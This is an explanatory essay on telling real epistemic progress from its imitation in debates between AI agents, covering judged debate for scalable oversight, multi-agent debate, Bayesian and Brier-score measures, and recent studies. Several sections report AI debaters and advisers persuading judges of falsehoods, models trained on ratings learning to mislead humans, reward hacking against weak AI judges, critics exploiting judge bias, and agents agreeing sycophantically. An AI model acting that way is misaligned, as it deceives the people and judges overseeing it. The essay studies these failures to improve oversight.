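# Measuring epistemic progress and its imitation in debates between AI agents

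## What is epistemic progress in an argument between machines, and what imitates it?

In a debate between AI agents, two or more AI systems exchange arguments about a question, either to reach a better answer among themselves or to help a judge choose one. The agents are usually large language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text how to continue a passage and can therefore answer questions and write out reasoning. Researchers took up debate because another copy of a model might catch its errors, and because people will need help with answers that are too hard for them to check alone.

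Agents in a debate can change their answers, reach agreement, or persuade others without anyone getting closer to the truth. *Epistemic progress* is a gain, caused by the arguments, in accuracy, in understanding, or in how well an agent's *credences* (the probabilities it gives to claims) fit the evidence. *Mimicry* is the visible signs of progress without such a gain. It doesn't require intent, since a model's habit of agreeing politely can produce it.

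### Two procedures

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) sets out the basic form of multi-agent debate. Several copies of a model answer a question separately. A program then pastes the other agents' responses into each agent's prompt and asks for an updated response, a step that can be repeated. With three agents and two rounds, debate got 81.8% of arithmetic problems right, against 67.0% for a single agent and 69.0% for a majority vote without discussion. On grade-school word problems the lead over voting was smaller, 85.0% to 81.0%, with an error margin of nearly four points on each figure. More interestingly, in some cases every agent began with a wrong answer and the group still finished with the right one, which a vote among the opening answers could not have achieved. But Du and colleagues also found their agents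 rather "agreeable", which makes such successes harder to interpret. In one printed exchange, an agent counts 225 gems in a treasure chest, reads another agent's correct working, and arrives at 560. A round later it says it agrees with 595, the right answer, but its message contains no working of its own.

Judged debate has a different origin. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. For example, when asked where to go on vacation, Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The judge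 never has to survey every consideration about either place, because the game is zero-sum and each debater has a motive to bring up the one that hurts the other most.

All of this depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question. In their experiment, the judge was a simple image classifier, and the debaters could reveal only a few pixels of each picture. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The honest debater may have less of an advantage when the arguments are in words. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) discusses the "obfuscated arguments" problem, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano (a co-author of the original proposal) described in 2020. In such cases, the debater with the wrong answer builds an argument so long and tangled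 that the other has no short reply.

In multi-agent debate, the agents who argue should themselves improve. In judged debate, any progress has to show up in the judge, because a debater who switches to a new argument has conceded. Irving and colleagues note that this is unlike a human discussion, where both sides learn.

### Accuracy, evidence and understanding

The philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed to judge social practices, such as asking a friend or trusting testimony, by their *veritistic value*. *Veritistic Social Epistemology* (2000) defines this as how far a practice tends to promote or inhibit knowledge, where knowledge means only true belief. Olsson (2011), in *A Simulation Approach to Veritistic Social Epistemology*, explains how Goldman measures it. A degree of belief in the true answer has a value equal to its strength, so someone who gives 0.8 to rain tomorrow scores 0.8 if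 it rains. In Goldman's example, four people hold credences of 0.40, 0.70, 0.90 and 0.20 in a true claim. After they apply some practice, which could be a debate, their credences are 0.70, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.80. The group's mean has risen from 0.55 to 0.75, but the mean does not show that the third person went from being nearest the truth to being furthest from it. Goldman would also average over many applications of the practice, so that one lucky outcome has little effect on the result.

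In reply to the objection that computing this value requires already knowing the truth, Olsson argues that one can often rate a practice without knowing the answer in a given case. If a meteorologist is equally reliable on wet and dry days, one can rate her without knowing the weather. If she isn't, say because she always predicts rain, one works out the value of asking her in each kind of weather and weights it by the probability of that weather. This seems right, but applying it to AI debate requires somebody to establish how reliable the procedure is, usually on questions with known answers, and then assume that the reliability carries over to the hard questions that made debate attractive.

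Someone can also use evidence well and become less accurate, or use it badly and become more accurate. A juror may follow honest but mistaken testimony to a false verdict through no fault of their own, while another misreads a document and reaches the truth by luck. The fit between credence and evidence therefore needs separate treatment, although many philosophers think its value derives from accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) calls them veritists, meaning that they take accuracy to be the only fundamental epistemic value. A theorem by Hilary Greaves and David Wallace gives veritists a reason to care about evidence. Suppose an agent knows which pieces of evidence might arrive and must plan a response to each. On a suitable measure of accuracy, the plans with the highest expected score, by the agent's present credences,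 are exactly those that follow Bayes' rule (set out below). Following the evidence is then the best policy for reaching the truth, even though it will fail in some cases.

Understanding requires more than a well-placed credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives a generic account in which a person who understands something grasps connections, such as what depends on what or what follows from what. Alison Hills calls the ability involved "cognitive control", which includes drawing further inferences from the connection. Catherine Elgin and others emphasize the ability to handle new cases. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen and predict how changing one part will affect the rest. Kareem Khalifa holds that this takes no special ability, only the ordinary ones scientists use to test explanations. Either way, the feeling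 of understanding is poor evidence of understanding. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often think they know how a helicopter gets its lift but are badly wrong.

Philosophers disagree about whether one person can give another understanding by telling them something. Myles Burnyeat thought that understanding cannot be passed on the way knowledge can. A person can learn a train time by being told it, but a class may hear a teacher explain diabetes and remember the sentences without understanding them. Stephen Grimm replies that anyone with the right background can understand why someone was late from being told "traffic". This matters for debate because an agent that adopts another's correct answer becomes more accurate but may not gain any understanding.

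### One changed answer, five explanations

Suppose three agents have to decide whether 91 is a prime number. Agent A answers yes, because 91 is odd and neither 3 nor 5 divides it. Agent B answers no, because 7 × 13 = 91. Agent C also answers no, and says it is certain but gives no reason. After reading both replies, A writes that it has considered the other responses and now agrees that 91 is not prime.

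This is a correction and a case of *peer adoption*, a change to an answer that another agent had given. A may have changed its answer because of B's factorisation, because it was outnumbered two to one, or because C sounded sure. It might also have changed its answer just because it was asked a second time, regardless of who had spoken in between. Or A may have changed only its *stated position*, the answer it reports, while still treating 91 as prime in everything else it does. The transcript fits all five explanations, so an experimenter has to rerun the exchange with something changed to tell them apart.

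| What may have moved A | What the experimenter alters | What to expect if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| A good argument | Replaces B's factorisation with a bad reason of similar length, such as "91 ends in 1" | A changes for the sound reason and holds out against the bad one |
| A count of heads | Deletes all reasons and varies how many agents answer no | A's answer follows the count |
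| Deference to confidence | Keeps C's answer but rewrites "certain" as "inclined to think" | A changes less often |
| Instability when asked again | Asks A a second time without showing it any other answer | A changes about as often as before |
| A change of statement only | Leaves the exchange in view and asks A to list the primes between 85 and 95 | A still puts 91 on the list |

Asking A again without the other answers is an example of a *matched control*, an otherwise identical run in which the agent sees none, or only part, of what the others contributed. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that 37% of answers changed in such a control on questions where the agents had disagreed. Some of those changes were corrections, which are gains in accuracy that can't be attributed to the debate.

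None of these tests works on a single run, because an agent that often changes its mind unprompted could have done so in that run. More than one explanation can also apply. A might need both the factorisation and a second voice to change its mind. Deleting either would then make the change disappear, and a careless experimenter would name whichever one they had deleted as the cause.

To check for a change of statement, the experimenter has to keep the exchange in the model's input while changing the question, because a language model normally retains nothing from a conversation once the text is removed. If A called 91 prime again in a fresh session, that would show only that the earlier exchange was no longer in its input. Even with the exchange kept, it is debatable what a model's "position" amounts to beyond its behaviour in context. Still, the agreement models express can differ from the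 answers they choose. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, varied the tone of debates on opinion questions and found that reported agreement varied widely, while the option chosen at the end was the same as at the start in over 90% of comparisons.

Suppose A passes all of this, and B's argument really did change A's answer. A may still not understand its mistake, which was to stop testing divisors at 5 when it should also have tried 7. An agent that understands this will also get 119 right, which is 7 × 17 and passes the same incomplete check, while an agent that has only accepted a fact about 91 may well call 119 prime.

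### What a warranted change looks like in numbers

Take a true-or-false claim to which an agent gives a credence of 0.5. A signal arrives that is right 80% of the time, whichever way the truth lies. It could be an instrument reading or the report of another agent. *Bayesian updating* means that the new credence in the claim equals the old credence in it conditional on what the agent has learned. If the signal points to "true", the calculation is

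(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8.

If it points to "false", the same rule gives 0.2. The credence before the evidence is the *prior*, and the credence after it is the *posterior*.

Before the signal comes, the agent regards the two readings as equally likely, so its expected posterior is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, the same as its current credence. It expects its credence to move by 0.3 but can't say in which direction. A sequence is a *martingale* if its expected next value, given everything so far, equals its present value. Credences should have this property because an agent that could foresee its credence rising on average would already have grounds for the higher figure and ought to hold it now.

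Someone who knows the answer expects the agent's posterior to move toward the truth on average. If the claim is true, the signal points the right way with probability 0.8, and the expected posterior is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If the claim is false, the expected posterior is 0.32, which again puts 0.68 on the truth. The agent doesn't know whether the claim is true, so its own expectation is the average of 0.68 and 0.32, which equals its prior of 0.5. Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, prove the general result that, whatever the true state is, the expected posterior on that state is never lower than the prior.

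The *Brier score* is a loss that measures the same improvement, so lower is better. It is the squared difference between a credence and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if false), averaged over questions. At a credence of 0.5, the agent scores 0.25 whatever the outcome. After the signal, its credence is 0.2 from the outcome with probability 0.8 and 0.8 from it with probability 0.2, so its expected score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. The signal misleads the agent one time in five, and the score is then 0.64. The update is just as warranted in those cases, so one debate that ends badly proves little about how the agents reasoned.

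The Brier score squares the difference between credence and truth because Goldman's measure, which is simply the credence in the truth, rewards overstatement. Under Goldman's measure, an agent with a credence of 0.8 expects a value of 0.68 if it reports 0.8, and 0.80 if it reports complete certainty. Under the Brier score, the same exaggeration raises its expected loss from 0.16 to 0.20. A measure is called *strictly proper* if an agent expects to do best only by reporting the credence it actually holds, and Greaves and Wallace need this property for their theorem.

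The example can easily be changed to show mimicry. Suppose the agent hears a speaker who sounds 80% reliable but is in fact guessing. The agent moves to 0.8 or 0.2 as before and could give the same reasons for it. Its average credence is still 0.5, so it passes the martingale test. But its expected Brier score is now 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.34, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by not listening. Passing the test is necessary for rational updating but far from sufficient, since an agent that ignores every signal also passes, and its score stays at 0.25 forever.

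Treating an argument as a signal departs from the formal theory, in which an agent with probabilistic credences gives full credence to every tautology from the outset. If that requirement is extended to arithmetic, an ideal agent would have rejected "91 is prime" before the debate began and would have learned nothing from B's factorisation. Real agents have not worked out everything that follows from what they know, so they can learn from an argument. The 80% represents how often arguments of that sort support the correct answer.

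Following the majority isn't always a fault. Suppose, with the same numbers, that A has one 80% signal in favour of a claim, so its credence is 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. Two other agents, each also right 80% of the time, report that the claim is false. If their errors are independent, each report divides the odds by 4, so A should drop to odds of 1 to 4, a credence of 0.2, even though it has been given no reasons. If one of them just repeats the other, only one report counts, and A should stop at 0.5. Copies of one model tend to share mistakes, so the right credence is likely to be somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5, but we can't tell where from the transcript.

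## When the right answer is known, does persuasion follow it?

Researchers who already know the answer to a question can check whether a debate moved its judge toward that answer. In most experiments on judged debate, the experimenters take questions from a test with an answer key, hide the key from the judge, and measure *judge accuracy*, the share of verdicts that match the key. This number means little on its own, because the judge may already have known many of the answers, so they also record what the same judge answers without help and treat the difference in accuracy as the gain from debate. Many studies add a comparison called *consultancy*, in which one AI adviser argues for a single answer, often one the experimenters picked at random, and the judge can ask it questions.

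A debater's *win rate* is the share of debates in which the judge picks its side. Developers can measure it without knowing the right answers, so they could reward debaters for winning on questions that nobody can answer yet. This makes sense only if debaters with higher win rates also lead the judge to the right answer more often, which researchers can check only on questions with known answers.

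### Debaters who have read the story

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that debate can favor the correct answer. The study used hard reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories several thousand words long. Two copies of a model read the story and argued for opposite answers before a judge without access to it. They debated for three rounds, with up to 150 words per turn, and could quote from the story. A program checked each quotation against the text, and the judge was told to trust only those that matched.

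An AI judge answered 76% of questions correctly after a debate, against 48% when it saw only the question and the two possible answers. Human judges got 88%, against 60% without help. A single adviser helped less, taking the AI judge to 54% and people to 78%. The AI judge scored 92.5% when it could read the story the questions were about, so debate closed about three-fifths of the gap between its accuracy without the story and with it. The human results come from 21 annotators, who made 953 judgements in the test phase. Letting them question the debaters between rounds didn't improve their accuracy, which is surprising because they could have asked about whatever they were unsure of.

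These judges could also tell fairly well when they were right. A judge is *well calibrated* if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. People had better Brier scores after debates than after consultancy, and they tended to be underconfident. When Khan and colleagues discarded verdicts with confidence below 75%, they kept 65% of the questions, and 94% of the remaining verdicts were right.

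To see whether more persuasive debaters are better for the judge, they built twenty debaters of varying skill. Some of these wrote several versions of each argument, and a second model picked the one most likely to win the judge over. The debaters then met in a tournament and earned Elo ratings, the kind that chess players have. A debater with rating E₁ beats one with rating E₂ with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

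Each debater also had one rating for defending the right answer and another for defending the wrong one. When a debater argues against a copy of itself, the formula puts the judge's accuracy at 50% if the two ratings are equal, however high they are, and at about 76% if the rating for the right answer is 200 points higher. So greater persuasiveness makes the judge more accurate only if it helps a debater more when it defends the right answer. In this experiment, the advantage of having the right answer grew as debaters became more persuasive, and so did judge accuracy on a separate set of questions.

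More persuasive advisers had the opposite effect, which can happen when persuasiveness improves more for wrong answers than for right ones. An adviser convinces the judge with probability *c* when it argues for the right answer and *w* when it argues for the wrong one. If it gets each assignment equally often, judge accuracy is (*c* + 1 − *w*)/2. With *c* = 0.8 and *w* = 0.4, the judge is right 70% of the time. If the adviser improves to *c* = 0.9 and *w* = 0.7, it wins more often, but the judge is right only 60% of the time. If the adviser always wins, the judge is right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Khan and colleagues found that selecting for persuasive arguments helped advisers more when they were arguing for wrong answers. They suspect that the models' earlier training had already made them good at defending correct answers, which left more room to improve at defending wrong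 ones.

The judges became more accurate, but a good part of that gain may have come from seeing the relevant passages, so these results don't show that debate makes judges reason better. The debaters had facts that the judges lacked, and the quotation checker guaranteed that some of those facts were real. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without the checker, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story.

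### When nothing is hidden from the judge

To help people oversee systems that are better than they are at mathematics or science, debate has to work when the judge can see everything and still can't tell who is right. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, as in the earlier experiment. In the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, general knowledge, science and questions about images, the judge saw the same material as the debaters. Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 debated, and four models of varying strength judged.

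Debate beat consultancy throughout. But as Kenton and colleagues point out, consultancy with a randomly assigned answer is easy to beat, because the adviser is wrong half the time and has no opponent. The unaided judge is a harder baseline. On the tasks with a hidden article, debate helped every judge except the weakest, though all of them did better still when they could read the article. On the text tasks with nothing hidden, debate helped GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037), made no clear difference to Gemini Pro 1.0 (p = 0.1), and lowered the accuracy of both the weakest judge and Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging copies of itself. On questions with images, the difference was again too small to distinguish from chance.

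The link between win rate and truth was weaker too. Debaters still had higher ratings when they defended the right answer, but this advantage did not clearly grow with skill as it had before. Picking the most persuasive of four arguments seemed to raise a debater's rating without significantly raising judge accuracy.

Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the AI argued for the answer it would itself have chosen. These choices were right 88% of the time on the hidden-article tasks. A lone adviser convinced the judge about equally well whether its choice was right or wrong. When an opponent argued back, the judge was much better at spotting a wrong choice but somewhat more likely to reject a right one. On the hidden-article tasks, the judge was still more accurate with the lone adviser. A judge that always agrees with an adviser who is right 88% of the time will score 88% without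 learning when to disagree.

More recent experiments with stronger models help explain the mixed record. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had one model propose a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A second model, the critic, could agree or disagree, and a weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. They scored judges by macro-F1, which rates performance on correct and incorrect solutions separately and averages the two, so that a judge can't do well by approving everything. Debate raised this score by 14 to 16 percentage points, compared with hearing only the proposer, in three of the five pairings of debater and judge, though one of those gains fell to 7 points with a simpler prompt. Debate had no effect in the other two pairings.

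Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked what the critic said. A more familiar condition, that the debater is better at checking solutions than at producing them, did not predict the results. It held in all five pairings, including the two in which debate failed. With only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis, and they could not separate its two conditions because they always held or failed together. They also found that nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. Later rebuttals hardly ever changed the verdict, so it is debatable how much of the gain to credit to debate rather than to a second opinion from a good critic.

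The choice of judge can even reverse the effect. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested several AI judges on debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known developments in science and technology. The judges answered first on their own and then again after seeing the debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although this could have been chance (p = 0.068). The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is about the same as guessing. Judge accuracy therefore shows only whether a set of arguments helped or misled a particular judge.

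### Judges who already have an opinion

People usually come to a debate with views of their own, so for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose judges by their beliefs about COVID-19. From 650 candidates, they recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs and 34 sceptics. The judges assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific articles. Judges with mainstream beliefs could still get a claim wrong. For example, someone who believes in masks might reject the true claim that home-made cloth masks work less well than surgical ones.

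Each judge gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, spent three rounds with either two opposing AI debaters or one AI adviser, and then answered again. GPT-4o played all the AI roles, with access to reference sources. The lone adviser defended the true answer about half the time. The study included 448 sessions of each kind. The project also covered climate claims, but only AI judges assessed those.

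| Judges' prior beliefs | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser | Debate's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |

Debates helped mainstream and sceptical judges equally, by about 7 points. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate's lead over the single adviser was larger for mainstream judges, but this is because the adviser made mainstream judges worse and sceptics better. The difference between the groups is also uncertain, as a model that allowed for repeated answers by the same person did not find it reliable (p = 0.13). Debate's 4.7-point lead among sceptics was not statistically significant according to the main text (p = 0.2), although a figure caption gives p < 0.01.

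Mainstream judges changed their answer in 38.3% of sessions with a single adviser and 24.1% of debates, but their accuracy fell with the adviser and rose with debate. Counting changed answers as progress would therefore have ranked the two procedures in the wrong order. These judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with the adviser and 8.6% of debates. Debate's main advantage over the adviser was that judges who started with the right answer were more likely to keep it. It was not reliably better at turning wrong answers into right ones, at any level of initial confidence.

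A single adviser did little good overall, even though correct advisers were more persuasive than incorrect ones. When a correct adviser opposed a judge's wrong answer, the judge ended up right in 74.7% of 83 sessions, or about 62. When an incorrect adviser opposed a right answer, the judge ended up wrong in 50.7% of 140 sessions, or about 71. More judges switched from right to wrong than from wrong to right because more of them started out right. A measure of how much more persuasive true arguments are can therefore look encouraging while the people who hear the arguments become less accurate.

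Debate also moved judges' confidence in the right direction. Rahman and colleagues used a score that rises when a judge becomes more confident in the right answer or less confident in the wrong one. Debate raised this score by 14.6 points for sceptics and 15.3 for mainstream judges. The single adviser raised it by 6.9 points for sceptics, which could have been chance, and lowered it by 12.6 for mainstream judges.

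Judges were better calibrated after debate, with a Brier score of 0.231 against 0.335 after the single adviser, but both scores were poor. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after the adviser. After debate, judges were right 70.1% of the time, so stating 70% confidence in every answer would have scored 0.21. These scores may misrepresent the judges' confidence, though, because someone who marks 30 on a scale from 0 to 100 probably means they are unsure, but if the mark is read as a probability, it is scored as a belief that their answer is probably wrong.

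In the human part of their study, Carro and colleagues found a similar result with newer debaters. Across five conditions, 507 people each judged a single debate or equivalent. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), while accuracy with a single adviser stayed about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

 

The size of that gain is uncertain, because the debate group happened to start below 50% and finished not far above it. Guessing a second time would probably have raised its score too. In another condition, Carro and colleagues asked people about a related claim after the debate, such as a question about an accident in 2000 after a debate about US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. People were right 58.4% of the time, which they take as a sign that the benefit carried over. But the 95% interval ran from 49% to 67%, so these people may have been guessing.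 Neither this study nor the one on COVID-19 claims had a group that answered twice with no arguments in between, so we don't know how many people would have changed their minds on reflection alone.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) had people discuss five questions about science, logic and probability with an AI that was always right, always wrong, or right half the time. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they learned to discount the unreliable AI, going along with it 21% of the time, compared with 67% for the reliable one. Without that feedback, the AI that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that was always right only 38%. True claims had an advantage only among people who were already very confident. These results are less hopeful than those for the COVID-19 claims,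 perhaps because the questions were counterintuitive (students got 47% right in a trial run), which may have made the wrong answers easy to defend. A judge also lacks feedback when assessing questions that nobody can answer.

### Counting confident errors

Judge accuracy treats a hesitant mistake and a confident one alike. Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, proposed a measure that separates them. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. One AI agent explained the right answer neutrally, a second argued forcefully for a wrong one, and a third chose between them. The *persuasion override rate* (POR) is the share of questions on which the judge picks the falsehood. The *confidence-weighted persuasion override rate* (CW-POR) weights each verdict by the judge's confidence, *c*:

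CW-POR = (sum of *c* over questions where the judge picked the falsehood) / (sum of *c* over all questions).

The confidence score is the product of two measures. The judge model rates its own certainty from 1 to 5, and the experimenters use its output probabilities to calculate how strongly it favours one answer over the other. In their example, a rating of 4 out of 5 and a probability of 0.92 give 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736.

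Suppose two judges answer five questions each, and both get two wrong.

| | Confidence when wrong | Confidence when right | POR | CW-POR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 0.9, 0.7 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 | 2/5 = 0.40 | 1.6/3.2 = 0.50 |
| Second judge | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 2/5 = 0.40 | 0.6/3.0 = 0.20 |

The weighted rate reflects the fact that the first judge is most confident when it is wrong. But the rate is a ratio, so it depends only on relative confidence. If the first judge halved all its confidences, it would still score 0.50. A judge that is equally confident every time scores the same as its unweighted rate, however high or low that confidence is. The weighted rate can therefore miss overconfidence that the Brier score would penalise.

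Agarwal and Khanna tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and found that forceful falsehoods could win, often with high confidence. Most of the models were least vulnerable when both answers had a limit of 90 to 120 words. This matters because an AI system that reads the web will often find a dull truth next to an exciting falsehood. However, the experiment can't establish whether the style or the content of the false answer misled the judge. That would also require a forceful advocate for the truth, and pairs of answers in the same style. The experiment also didn't include a judge who saw no arguments, so the judge may already have believed the misconception, in which case the false answer didn't change its mind. And since neither agent could reply to the other, the results are little help in judging whether lies are harder to defend than to refute.

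### Training models to win

Most of the evidence so far comes from models that researchers prompted to argue, or whose most persuasive arguments they selected. Training is a harder test of whether persuasion follows truth, because a model can learn whatever earns approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that training on human ratings can favour convincing but wrong answers, raising approval without raising correctness. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found a related pattern in political persuasion, where more persuasive systems made less accurate claims. This doesn't by itself show that listeners' beliefs became less accurate, and many political opinions have no known right answer to check them against.

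An opponent that points out errors might keep training from rewarding wrong answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker AI judge deciding which solutions to reward. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, it also saw a critique written by a copy of the model, which earned more reward the more often the judge rejected the solution. The researchers used an answer key only for measurement.

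Without a critic, the model learned to get wrong answers past the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts tracked correctness less and less closely. With a critic, the verdicts stayed informative for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% without a critic, and stayed near its peak. Training directly on the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap left by training without a critic. Slower training might account for some of the delay in the decline, since the debate version used a quarter of the learning rate and spent only half of each batch on solutions, but it would not explain the higher peak.

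The critic could also learn to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers. A limit of up to 150 words solved this, but prevented some fuller explanations. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to exploitation of the judge by default. They also discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. They attribute the difference partly to the easier problems in that experiment, which the model could mostly solve before training. Winning can therefore remain linked to truth after training, but so far this has required careful adjustment of the game, on problems where researchers could use the answer key to check whether the adjustment had worked.

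### Correct verdicts for bad reasons

All of these measures need an answer key, and keys exist mainly for questions that people can already settle. The keys can also be wrong. While running debates on another set of programming problems, Elasky and colleagues found that some official tests did not match the problems' instructions, so a judge who reasoned correctly about those problems could have been marked wrong.

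Even a perfect answer key checks only the judge's verdict. Elasky and colleagues also examined the written reasoning behind correct verdicts to see whether judges had worked through the solution themselves. In one of the two pairings that debate did not help, the judge had worked through the solution in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It had begun to summarise what the critic said instead of checking it, yet its overall score hardly changed. The samples were small, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its verdict. Still, a judge that repeats a reliable critic will be right as often as the critic, so it will score the same as an equally accurate judge that finds the errors itself.

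## Does debate make a group more accurate than voting?

In multi-agent debate, a program rather than a judge usually decides the result, by reporting the agents' most common answer after the last round. Voting can raise accuracy by itself, which makes it hard to tell what the arguments contributed. Suppose three agents each have a 60% chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly, and their errors are independent. At least two of them will be right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 0.648. To show that discussion helps, a debate among these agents has to beat 64.8%, not just the 60% expected from a single agent.

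The baseline for debate is *majority voting*, called *self-consistency* when one model supplies all the answers. Debate beat voting in Du and colleagues' original experiments. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared the two on a wider range of tests and found the opposite.

### Five agents, seven benchmarks

Five agents, all copies of one model, answered questions from seven benchmarks, which covered arithmetic, grade-school word problems, medicine, formal logic, common sense, plausible continuations of a passage, and choosing the more helpful or harmless of two texts. They debated in three layouts. In the decentralised layout, every agent read all the others' responses. In the sparse layout, each agent read only some of them. In the centralised layout, one agent collected the responses and wrote the updated answer. Debates ran for two, three or five rounds, while the vote used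 only the five opening answers.

| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Worst debate | 65.5% (centralised, two rounds) | 56.7% (centralised, five rounds) |
| Best debate | 73.8% (decentralised, two rounds) | 69.9% (sparse, two rounds) |
| Majority vote | 76.9% | 72.4% |

On average, no form of debate was as accurate as voting. With both models, longer debates in the decentralised and sparse layouts were also less accurate than shorter ones.

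With Qwen, voting's entire lead over debate comes from the two mathematical benchmarks. Voting got 99% of the arithmetic right, against 76% for the best debate, and 94% of the word problems, against 89%. On the other five benchmarks, that debate averaged 70.3% and voting 69.1%. With Llama, voting still led on those five, but by only about 1.5 points. The results are therefore stronger evidence that debate adds little than that it generally lowers accuracy. Tests with larger models also suggest that debate makes little difference. When three GPT-4 agents debated, they scored within about 1.5 points of their own vote on each of four benchmarks.

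Part of the disagreement with Du and colleagues may come from how answers are extracted from responses. When Choi and colleagues used the earlier extraction rule, debate beat voting on word problems by 75.3% to 67.0%. When they told agents to put the final answer in a fixed format, voting won by 94.0% to 88.7%. The earlier rule had marked many correct responses wrong, which lowered voting's score more than debate's.

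### Why exchanging votes doesn't change the average belief

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a model of how agents answer and update. Suppose a question has K options and option 1 is correct. Each agent holds a positive number for each option, α₁ to α_K, which works like a running tally in that option's favour. To answer, the agent draws a set of probabilities from a *Dirichlet distribution*, a standard distribution over such sets whose average here matches the proportions of the tallies. It then draws an answer using those probabilities. Over many draws, it gives the correct answer with probability

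p = α₁ / S, where S = α₁ + … + α_K.

This p is the agent's belief in the correct answer. In a round of debate, the agent sees n answers, including its own, and adds one to the relevant tally for each. If c of them are correct, its new belief is (α₁ + c)/(S + n).

When all the agents hold the same belief, each of the n answers is correct with probability p, so c averages np. By definition, α₁ equals pS. Therefore

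expected new belief = (pS + pn) / (S + n) = p.

The same calculation applies in every later round, so the belief is a martingale. This process is called Pólya's urn, in which someone draws a ball, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. The mix of colours can drift a long way, but the expected share of each colour stays the same.

Take three agents who each hold tallies of 3 for the correct answer and 2 for the wrong one, so each has a belief of 0.6. On average, 1.8 of their three answers will be correct, and the expected belief after one round is (3 + 1.8)/8 = 0.6. Individual debates can go either way:

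| Correct opening answers | Probability | Each agent's belief after one round | Chance that a new vote is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.064 | 0.375 | 0.316 |
| 1 | 0.288 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.432 | 0.625 | 0.684 |
| 3 | 0.216 | 0.750 | 0.844 |
| Average | | 0.600 | 0.642 |

A vote on the opening answers is correct with probability 0.648, so in this example voting before the debate is slightly more accurate than voting after it. During the debate the agents all read the same three answers, so an unlucky set misleads all of them together.

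Someone who knows the correct answer would normally expect evidence to move a rational agent's credence toward it. Here that person would expect no movement, because the agents learn only how often agents like themselves give each answer.

The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it hears from. This is true of identical agents that all hear from one another, but may not be true in the sparse layout. Choi and colleagues only conjecture that the result roughly holds there. If the agents differ, their individual beliefs can drift, but the group's pooled belief is still a martingale when all agents hear from one another and their tallies have equal totals.

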